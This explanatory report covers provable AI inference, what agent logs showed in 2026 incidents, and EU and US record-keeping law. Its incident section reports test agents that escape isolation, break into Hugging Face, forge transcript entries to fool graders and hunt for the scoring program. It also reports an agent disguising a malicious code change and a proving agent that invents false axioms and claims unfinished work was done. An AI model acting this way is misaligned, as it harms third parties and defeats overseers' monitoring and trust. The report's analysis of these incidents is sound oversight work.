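In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source system for proofs of this kind. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic sees uses for it in consumer products, internal security and checking whether developers comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

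The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model from Meta that uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. They replaced its floating-point arithmetic with integers to avoid rounding differences between runs. The system works in three steps:

1. **Commitment.** The provider processes the weights once, which takes about 39 minutes, and publishes a 6.5 MB commitment. Repeated proofs would eventually weaken the masking of the weights, so the commitment has a limited life. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts the limit at 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests in batches of 24.
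2. **Proof.** The prover runs the integer model on the request and proves that the calculation was correct. One H100 GPU takes 223 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each, or about 110 tokens a second.
3. **Verification.** The customer checks an 18.78 MB proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. This takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one, and requires neither a GPU nor the weights.

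For comparison, the team ran the model on eight H100s with vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Per GPU, proving took about 72 times as long as vLLM did across the runs, and about 94 times as long at the heaviest load. Both ratios are for processing prompts. Models take more GPU time to write a token than to read one, so the ratio would probably be lower for long replies. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). That is more than 5,000 times slower per token, though the hardware may have differed.

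### What the team proved in Lean

The team used Lean to prove three properties of the protocol. Completeness means an honest provider's proofs pass. Soundness means a dishonest provider has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. Zero knowledge means the proofs don't reveal the weights. Song notes that the zero-knowledge result doesn't yet cover batches, although the speed figures come from batches of 24.

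FlashProve has two verifiers. The slow one, written in Lean, is proven to accept only claims that the soundness result covers. The fast one, written in C++ for everyday use, has no such guarantee, but it agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof. Nobody has formally verified the prover. A bug there can't make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights. Infobae adds that proving time might reveal something about the weights, and that FlashProve doesn't hide the model's architecture.

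Anthropic also warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly. Someone has to read the Lean statements to check that they describe the intended protocol.

### What a FlashProve proof leaves open

By default, a proof shows that one token is the integer model's top choice after the preceding text. An optional mode checks every token of a stored reply, with no measurable loss of speed in the team's tests. Solberg points out that this mode uses a looser test than "top choice" and that a truncated reply still passes.

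Most services use floating-point arithmetic, so their replies rarely match the integer model's. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's top choice at every position. The integer and 16-bit versions disagreed on 6.8% of tokens in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Even at the lower rate, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout if tokens differed independently. A provider would have to serve the integer model itself to prove its replies exactly. Most services also pick tokens partly at random. Solberg writes that FlashProve doesn't check random choices, but Song writes that it can handle them if the seed is fixed.

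A proof also doesn't show that the committed weights belong to the advertised model. A provider could commit to a small model, advertise it as a large one and still produce a valid proof for every reply. Customers should therefore get the commitment from someone they trust to identify the model, as Ticong recommends. An evaluator who has tested the model would be a good choice.

FlashProve is not yet practical for tracing AI-written code. Its 1,024-token window holds perhaps 100 lines, including the prompt, and coding agents usually read far more than that before writing any code. Anthropic has announced no plans to add FlashProve to its commercial Claude services, and the software is an unmaintained research artifact, according to its repository.

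### Longer replies and ordinary arithmetic

Solberg's own system, Sable, handles up to 16,384 tokens and proves the whole reply, including random choices and where the reply stops. It proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. However, about 19,000 proofs would reveal the model's weights, so Sable suits only open models. It also relies on an integer version of the model, which scored 81.8% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original.

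Attestable, a startup that announced $20 million in funding in August, also has a 16,000-token limit, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. Infobae reports that the company claims a speed of 53 to 77 tokens a second but has not published its code.

Song's FlashProve-Next, which is not an Anthropic project, leaves the provider's floating-point model unchanged. It checks random pieces of the calculation and allows for rounding errors. If a fraction σ of the work is bad, k random checks find at least one bad piece with probability

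1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

If half the work is bad, seven checks will catch at least one bad piece more than 99% of the time. But a dishonest provider could keep generating proofs in private until the checks missed every bad piece. Song therefore uses 105 checks for each of three categories of work. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, the provider's chance of getting bad work past one category's checks is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹.

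The default settings still let a provider skip just under half of the work. Stricter settings require more checks. The evidence for the design is preliminary, since it comes from Song's single-author preprint, and the main test of full replies used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. In that test, proving took about 103 times as long as producing the reply. To reduce this overhead, Song suggests that providers commit to every reply but prove only a random 1%.

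## What the records showed in the agent incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested how much logs help when agents do something their operators didn't intend. In the best documented one, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July. OpenAI had extensive records of its agents' actions but learned of the intrusion only a week after it ended.

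The two main accounts, both published in August, are a technical report from OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote the second with an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### From the first message to attribution

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they could exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. Instead, many of them exchanged messages through an internal server for software packages, reached the internet and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

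| Date | What happened | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | Around 26 May, an OpenAI team sees such messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning of OpenAI's research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of the package server | Responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control of the server, and rebuild it |
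| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI is unaware |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | It doesn't know whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 July | An alert flags unusual activity on OpenAI's systems | Responders see no connection to Hugging Face |
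| 20 July | The two companies compare findings | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. A combination of security signals, which it sorts with a language model, revealed the breach, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But it could not identify the attacker from its records. The public learned who the attacker was five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

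OpenAI's alert on 19 July came eight days after the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face, and it was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, not the Hugging Face extraction. If the agents had not attacked that infrastructure, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover the extraction.

The companies made the connection by comparing records. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server. The shared identifiers that Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose for tracing tasks between organisations would probably not have helped, because an agent using stolen credentials has no reason to pass on those identifiers.

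### Alerts that staff read and misjudged

OpenAI's responders read the relevant record promptly and worked out on 27 June that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network, but they let the run continue. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response still didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

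During the intrusion, the records existed but nobody read them in time. The agents went from running their first command on a Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours, so even a daily review of the logs could have come too late. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours after a monitoring tool raised an alert. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that tool.

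OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It claims the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about their plans, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying this incident.

An earlier alert would also have been useless if staff had again let the run continue, so a new rule may matter more than the new monitor. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The alert of 27 June was genuine, so under this rule staff should have paused the run.

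OpenAI's account of what it noticed, and when, has had little independent checking. Its agreement with METR excluded its own investigation process, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat.

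Outsiders have found related activity that OpenAI had not disclosed. In September, Fortune (2026) reported on researchers who had found OpenAI agents exchanging messages on a public German wiki. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, and the researchers inferred from this circumstantial evidence that employees had probably learned of it and shut the agents down. PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents* reports that six groups of investigators found more than ten other such sites. Outsiders could find this activity because the agents had left messages on websites that OpenAI didn't control.

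### More text than people can read

METR found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files through the main message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. Many were millions of tokens long. If the average was two million, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years, to read them all.

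They therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. One of the reading agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader suggested the first may have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. METR found no specific sign that its AI readers had lied, but it isn't confident it would have noticed.

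Hugging Face had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's figure of about 17,600 actions, recovered from logs on a sandbox the attacker had used. AI agents reconstructed the sequence of events in hours instead of days. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It had to use GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. A company that plans to use AI to read its logs should check beforehand that the model will accept them.

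### Gaps and false entries

The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them, and its hour-by-hour account is approximate. It checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Many transcripts were also missing short stretches of activity, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset and wiped the latest entries.

To find out how much was missing from its transcripts, METR picked 100 messages from the message board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that they captured a bit over 90% of it. This is a good test of completeness because it compares two records that should agree, but it couldn't detect activity missing from both.

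The agents also falsified some of the records. They wrongly believed the scoring program would read their transcripts to see how they had reached their answers, so they looked for ways to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests of the technique, but better forgeries would have been harder to detect.

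OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless OpenAI means only the training runs it discusses in the same passage. METR's finding supports the earlier advice to record actions somewhere the agent can't reach.

OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents regained administrator access to the server that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed old messages, since it saw them try and fail, but it had no transcripts from that day. A copy of the log's root from 13 July, held by an outside witness, would have settled the question.

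The agents had trouble telling who had written each message. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. One agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature. METR could trace nearly any message to the transcript of the agent that wrote it, so it didn't have to rely on the signatures.

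### What the agents were trying to do

The records of the agents' actions are enough to answer most questions about what happened to Hugging Face, but they are much weaker evidence of why. According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared related to cybersecurity tests. This is consistent with an attempt either to steal answers or to learn how the scoring worked.

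OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR concluded, based largely on the agents' written reasoning, that they mainly wanted to understand the scoring program. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. The classifiers found an interest in the scoring program in 97 transcripts and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. When they had to choose a main motive, they chose the first for about 60% of the agents and the second for about 30%. These shares are rough estimates, because the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully and say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

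The agents' behaviour gives some support to METR's interpretation. They had already worked out the correct answers by a shortcut but expected the scoring program to reject them. Some agents ended their own runs early, or risked ruining them, to send other agents information about the scoring. An agent trying only to get the answer to its own task would have had no reason to do that.

The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions is stronger. In METR's sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, agents often recognised that what they were doing was unintended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Written reasoning isn't always reliable, but some agents seem to have assumed that the scoring program wouldn't see what they wrote, which makes it less likely that it was for show. Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work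 cheating, but it did so in late July, before METR's report.

OpenAI's data also show that unsolved tasks led agents to the message board. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. This finding doesn't depend on interpreting the agents' reasoning.

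### Delays in two other cases

An agent accessed the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. Its operator learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. The operator took at least six weeks to notice and at least ten more days to report. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay, because the operator already knew about the access during the second.

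An operator may fail to notice an intrusion because it kept no record, because nobody read the record, or because the reader didn't understand it. The dates in the Medicare case don't establish which of these happened, but the operator could later give an exact day for the access, which suggests that a record existed and nobody had read or understood it.

In July, Anthropic disclosed intrusions by its own agents, the earliest in April. The Decoder reports that in these incidents, as in OpenAI's, agents left their test environments to cheat on tasks. Some evidence of the April intrusions must have survived for Anthropic to report them in July, but that doesn't establish whether Anthropic learned of them from an alert, an outside complaint or a search of old logs, or how long it knew before telling the public.

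### Counting actions in monitored runs

In August, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence from its security tests. According to Cai, in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during the tests, and one created fake online identities to get into secure systems. AISI counted such actions across 122 monitored runs. Because it also recorded the runs in which nothing went wrong, it could calculate how often agents misbehaved.

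METR's transcripts were not a representative sample, because OpenAI had selected them for signs of the message board or the intrusion. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 that used the board were between about 1% and 6% of the total.

Even a complete record of 122 runs is a small sample. If an action occurred in none of them, we could say with 95% confidence only that it happens in fewer than about 2.4% of similar runs. A rate of 1% would mean hundreds of cases among tens of thousands of agents.

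## What the law requires to be recorded

The European Union's AI Act will require logs from one class of AI systems, starting in December 2027. Until then, record-keeping duties come mainly from older industry-specific rules, which apply to agents as they do to other software.

### Article 12 of the AI Act

Article 12 of the Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, covers high-risk systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that are relevant to:

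- identifying situations where the system may pose a risk, or where someone has substantially modified it;
- monitoring by the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name;
- monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

The article lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result.

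Providers of other high-risk systems must work out for themselves which events are relevant. For an agent that screens job applications, the model's version and the tool calls are probably relevant, since an investigator could hardly identify a risk without them. But the article does not mention model versions, tool calls, policy verdicts, or the person on whose authority an agent acted.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy the article when people and AI systems share high-risk work. Many serious failures in such work come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody carried out. That is a good reason to record more, but the paper's reading goes beyond the article's wording. The article explicitly requires the names of the people involved only for biometric identification, which suggests that legislators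 chose not to require them elsewhere.

Article 12 doesn't require tamper-proof logs either, and it has no other requirement about log integrity. TensorTrail's *EU AI Act Article 12*, a vendor's page, offers "immutable audit traces" with hash chains, Merkle roots and signatures to meet the article. These features are useful, but the article doesn't require them. A regulator could argue that a log anyone can edit doesn't provide the required traceability, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Those arguments might support ordinary access controls, but neither article requires protection against an operator who rewrites its own log. An agent that writes its own log could also comply with Article 12's wording.

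### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep any logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* explains that Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. A bank that runs a purchased agent on its own servers normally has the logs, and the provider may have none. With a cloud service, the provider probably has most of them. Neither article requires anyone to combine the provider's and deployer's logs into one record.

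Six months would have been enough in the Medicare case, where the operator learned in August what its agent had done in June, but it is short for harms that emerge slowly, such as hiring bias that shows up only after hundreds of decisions. By comparison, Article 18 requires providers to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years.

### Which agents are high-risk

An agent can be high-risk under the Act if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product covered by product-safety law, such as a medical device. Acting on its own is not enough to make an agent high-risk.

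| Agent | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Employment is a listed use |
| Scores consumers' creditworthiness | Yes | Credit assessment is a listed use |
| Closes valves in a gas network when pressure becomes dangerous | Yes | It is a safety component of critical infrastructure |
| Tunes a medical device to use less power | Normally not | Optimising performance is not a safety function |
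| Pays refunds or invoices | Normally not | Not a listed use |
| Writes and tests code | Normally not | Not a listed use, though the software it writes may be high-risk |

The medical-device example reflects a July 2026 amendment to the European Union's AI Act. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that only add convenience, automate tasks or improve performance don't qualify.

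Some systems with a listed use are exempt. For example, a recruitment agent that only sorts application files into folders may be exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task, unless it also profiles people. The provider must document why it considers the system exempt.

General-purpose agents are a difficult case because a customer can give them almost any task. If a company uses an ordinary office agent to rank job applicants, Article 25 makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, with the provider's duties. A company could easily take on those duties without realizing it.

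The July amendment mentions "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that assessment bodies use to describe the systems they are competent to examine. The code does not affect whether an agent is high-risk.

### The new dates

The duties for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Before the amendment, the Annex III date was 2 August 2026, which many vendors still advertise. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page that tracks the changes, notes that most guidance still describes the older text. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards for complying with the Act were late.

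The amendment moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act applies directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements, including those on keeping logs, to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent whose provider replaces the underlying model every few months may lose the exemption quickly, but the amendment doesn't settle whether a new model counts as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

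### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, breaches of fundamental rights, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to health, property or the environment. The provider must report once it has established a probable link to its system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes until it has informed the authorities.

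Although the postponement doesn't name Article 73, it covers the rules that define a high-risk system, so the article's reporting duty probably has no practical effect before December 2027. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay.

The deadlines run from the day the provider learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long an incident can go unnoticed. A provider that never reads its logs may never trigger a deadline. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring deployers to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

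### Liability for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may do more than Article 12 to make good records valuable, although it never mentions agents. It treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a product can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was negligent.

If an AI system that controls a home's heating overheats a boiler and starts a fire, the claimant must first present enough evidence to make the claim plausible. A court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the system's logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the damage, when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that the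 defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, which is much easier with a detailed record of what the system did.

The directive also relates to the logging requirement in Article 12. A court presumes a product is defective when it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the damage in question. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, include the lack of a legally required logging function among such breaches.

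However, the duty to disclose covers only evidence the manufacturer has. A company that deleted its logs on a lawful schedule has not refused to disclose them, though it may then have little evidence to defend itself. Claimants normally have three years to sue after learning of the damage, and the manufacturer's liability usually lasts ten years, so a log kept for six months could be deleted long before a claim is brought. A detailed log can also prove the claimant's case, which gives a company with a poor product a reason to keep fewer records.

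The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial losses. A customer who received too small a refund would have to rely on other law.

### Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Manufacturers must record each product's vulnerabilities and components, and keep a machine-readable list of at least the components it uses directly. A library that a coding agent added must therefore appear on the list, but the list doesn't have to show that an agent chose it. Products must also record security-relevant activity, such as access to data or changes to it, and let users opt out of this.

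Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send a warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Under the July amendment to the AI Act, high-risk systems that meet the Cyber Resilience Act's cybersecurity requirements count as meeting the corresponding ones in Article 15 of the AI Act.

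### Existing US rules on records

HIPAA, the main US federal law on health data, has long required hospitals and insurers to have audit controls that "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information. They must also give each user a unique identifier and review the records regularly. If an agent works through a nurse's login, the log attributes its actions to the nurse, so giving the agent a separate account is safer. HIPAA requires organisations to keep certain documentation for six years, but lawyers disagree about whether this includes raw activity logs.

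SEC Rule 17a-4 gives securities brokers two ways to store required records electronically. They can use storage that prevents anyone from changing or erasing a record, or they can keep a time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, complete enough to recreate the original. Vendors wrongly attribute this kind of requirement to the AI Act. Brokers must typically keep the records for three or six years. The rule covers specified business records, such as orders and messages to clients, so a broker must keep any such messages that an agent sends. The agent's chain of thought and internal searches may well fall outside the rule.

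### Bills on frontier AI

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident, such as the system hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism. The company would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. After an order, it would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (operating data), and the department would check compliance through an audit or other review. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating the emergency-order provisions.

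The duty to preserve data begins only with the order, and the bill sets no minimum for what a company must record beforehand. The bill also covers very few companies. The system must have cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A lawyer told TechTarget that these thresholds should ease fears of the bill reaching ordinary deployers.

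The bill also might not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, so the red-teaming exclusion may not apply. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", which might still include the break-in. The AI Act has a similar gap because it exempts most testing before a system reaches the market.

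On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants a vote before the current Congress ends in early January. If that fails, somebody will have to introduce it again.

Two state measures from 2026, Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1405, concern audits of AI developers. An auditor can examine only what a developer has kept, so audit duties indirectly push developers to keep records. Federal law could override such measures. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers on third-party audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that one of the bill's sponsors is drafting a version that would override only weaker state laws and would add audits of AI systems that help build new models.

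A narrower proposal, the AI INSIGHT Act, concerns agents on the federal government's civilian systems. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the bill's sponsor says it would let agencies see which agents are on their networks, limit the agents' access, watch what they do and shut them off.

Technical standards could make these general duties more precise. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on how to identify AI agents, grant them authority and trace their actions to whoever granted it. International standards bodies have been drafting ISO/IEC 24970, on logging in AI systems. Like the IETF drafts on audit trails, such documents are normally voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

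### The conflict with privacy law

A complete log of the shop's refund agent would contain customers' names, purchases and complaints, and would show what each clerk did all day. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep only the personal data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it. Customers can also ask the company to erase their data.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply where data-protection law provides otherwise, and the GDPR's right to erasure doesn't apply to data that EU or national law requires a company to keep. A company can therefore probably refuse to erase a necessary entry from a high-risk system's log during those six months. After that, it needs another justification, such as a legal claim it reasonably expects. A vague possibility of a lawsuit is a poor reason to keep every conversation for ten years. The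 exception for legal duties doesn't cover duties under US law, so a broker with European customers can't rely on Rule 17a-4 alone to refuse erasure.

One workable answer is Emirdag's method of keeping deletable content outside the chain and only its hash inside. But if a record is short or predictable, someone can recover it from a plain hash by hashing possible records until one matches. If the deleted text was "refund of $120.00 to customer 40718", and the shop has 100,000 customers and makes refunds of up to $1,000, there are about 10 billion combinations of customer and amount to try. A single graphics card can compute billions of SHA-256 hashes a second, so it would find the match within seconds. For this reason, European data-protection authorities have warned that a hash of personal data can itself be personal data.

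To prevent such guessing, the recorder can add a long random number s, called a salt, before hashing:

h = H(s, content)

The company stores the salt with the content, outside the chain, and deletes both together. With a 128-bit salt, someone who has only h would have to try up to 2¹²⁸ salts for every guess at the content. The company must also find and delete any copies in backups. Encrypting each customer's content with a separate key makes this easier, because destroying the key makes every copy unreadable.

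This only works if the chain contains no names or account numbers. The company can replace these with random identifiers and keep the list that links them to people in the deletable store. It can also record less. An auditor repeating the check on a refund needs the age of the order and the amount paid, but not the customer's address or the full text of the complaint. Once the company has deleted the content, nobody can repeat the check, so the company has to allow for likely investigations when it chooses the deletion date.

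### Where regulators accept proof

None of the laws above requires a company to prove its software correct. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires testing and an appropriate level of accuracy. Some certification schemes do accept formal proof as evidence.

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which regulators accept as a way to show that software is safe enough to fly. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, allows developers to replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis. Airbus had already used proofs instead of some unit tests for the A380.

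DO-333 addresses several weaknesses of proofs. The developer must show that the method never accepts a false claim and must justify every assumption. To replace tests that measure how much of the code has run, the developer must also show that the requirements are complete, which guards against vacuous specifications. The developer must still run some tests of the compiled program on the real hardware.

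A tool must be qualified if its result replaces a test. A language model could therefore, in principle, write the proof, as long as a qualified checker accepts it.

Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, such as smart cards and operating systems. The highest of its seven assurance levels, EAL7, requires developers to state the product's security functions and high-level design in formal notation and prove that the two correspond. Developers don't have to prove that the code implements the design, and the scheme has no higher level for products such as seL4, where the proof extends to the code.

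## What verification and logging cost

Almost all the cost of verifying software used to be experts' wages. Language models have made finding a proof much cheaper, so a larger share of the cost now comes from writing and reviewing specifications and keeping proofs up to date. The main expense of logs is reading them, since storage is cheap.

### The seL4 benchmark

Most discussions of cost start from seL4, the small operating-system kernel whose correctness proof dates from 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and its proof had about 200,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, or roughly 23 lines of proof per line of code. Klein et al. (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, break the effort down as follows:

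| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General tools, libraries and proof automation | 9 |
| Writing the formal models | 0.5 |
| Proving that the detailed design meets the abstract specification | 8 |
| Proving that the C code meets the detailed design | 3 |

The seL4 total of 22.7 person-years comes to $362 per line of code. The team expected a similar kernel to take only 8 person-years, or $127 per line, because the tools now existed. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives rounder figures of about 25 person-years for the original and under 10 for a repeat. An industry rule of thumb for certification at EAL6, the second-highest Common Criteria level, is $1,000 per line. The team's 2009 paper gave this figure as $10,000, a typo that Klein et al. later corrected.

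Much of the work of getting the abstract specification right is counted in the eight person-years of proof, not in the four or so person-months this breakdown lists for the specification itself. While proving that the specification and the detailed design agreed, the team made some 300 changes to the specification and 200 to the design. About half of these changes had to do with bugs in the algorithms or design.

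Proof length is no longer a useful guide to cost. Two experts using AI agents produced eight times as many lines of proof for the xv6 kernel in 102 days, and a typical proof in the Anthropic and Theorem study has about 600,000 lines.

### Half a day against five months

*An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that verified curve25519-dalek, a Rust library of elliptic-curve arithmetic used by the Signal messenger. CryptoProver ran Claude Fable 5 for 11.4 hours at a recorded cost of $466.99. Using figures from the paper, Inc. Russia reported that the job took half a day and under $500, when it had previously taken three specialists five months, but wrongly said that the tool had verified Signal's protocol.

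Sun and colleagues write that the two efforts are "not directly comparable". The experiment started from a version of the library that people had already verified, with the proofs and internal specifications of the main modules removed. The agent still had the contracts for the library's public functions, the vocabulary for stating specifications, and arithmetic facts it could use without proving them. People had also divided the work into an ordered list of targets. The original developers started without this help, and their five months is calendar time, not hours worked.

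The $467 covers only the final successful run. An early version of the system cost $1,452 and reported closing 97.1% of the proof obligations, but an audit found that 11 of its proofs relied on axioms the agent had invented. Ten of those axioms were false. Claude Code without CryptoProver's checks cost $1,117 and claimed to have finished when seven errors remained. A successful repeat with Claude Opus 4.8 cost $857 and took 62.3 hours. Two further runs, which left the specifications in place and removed proofs throughout the library, cost $748 and $730. All six runs together cost about $5,400.

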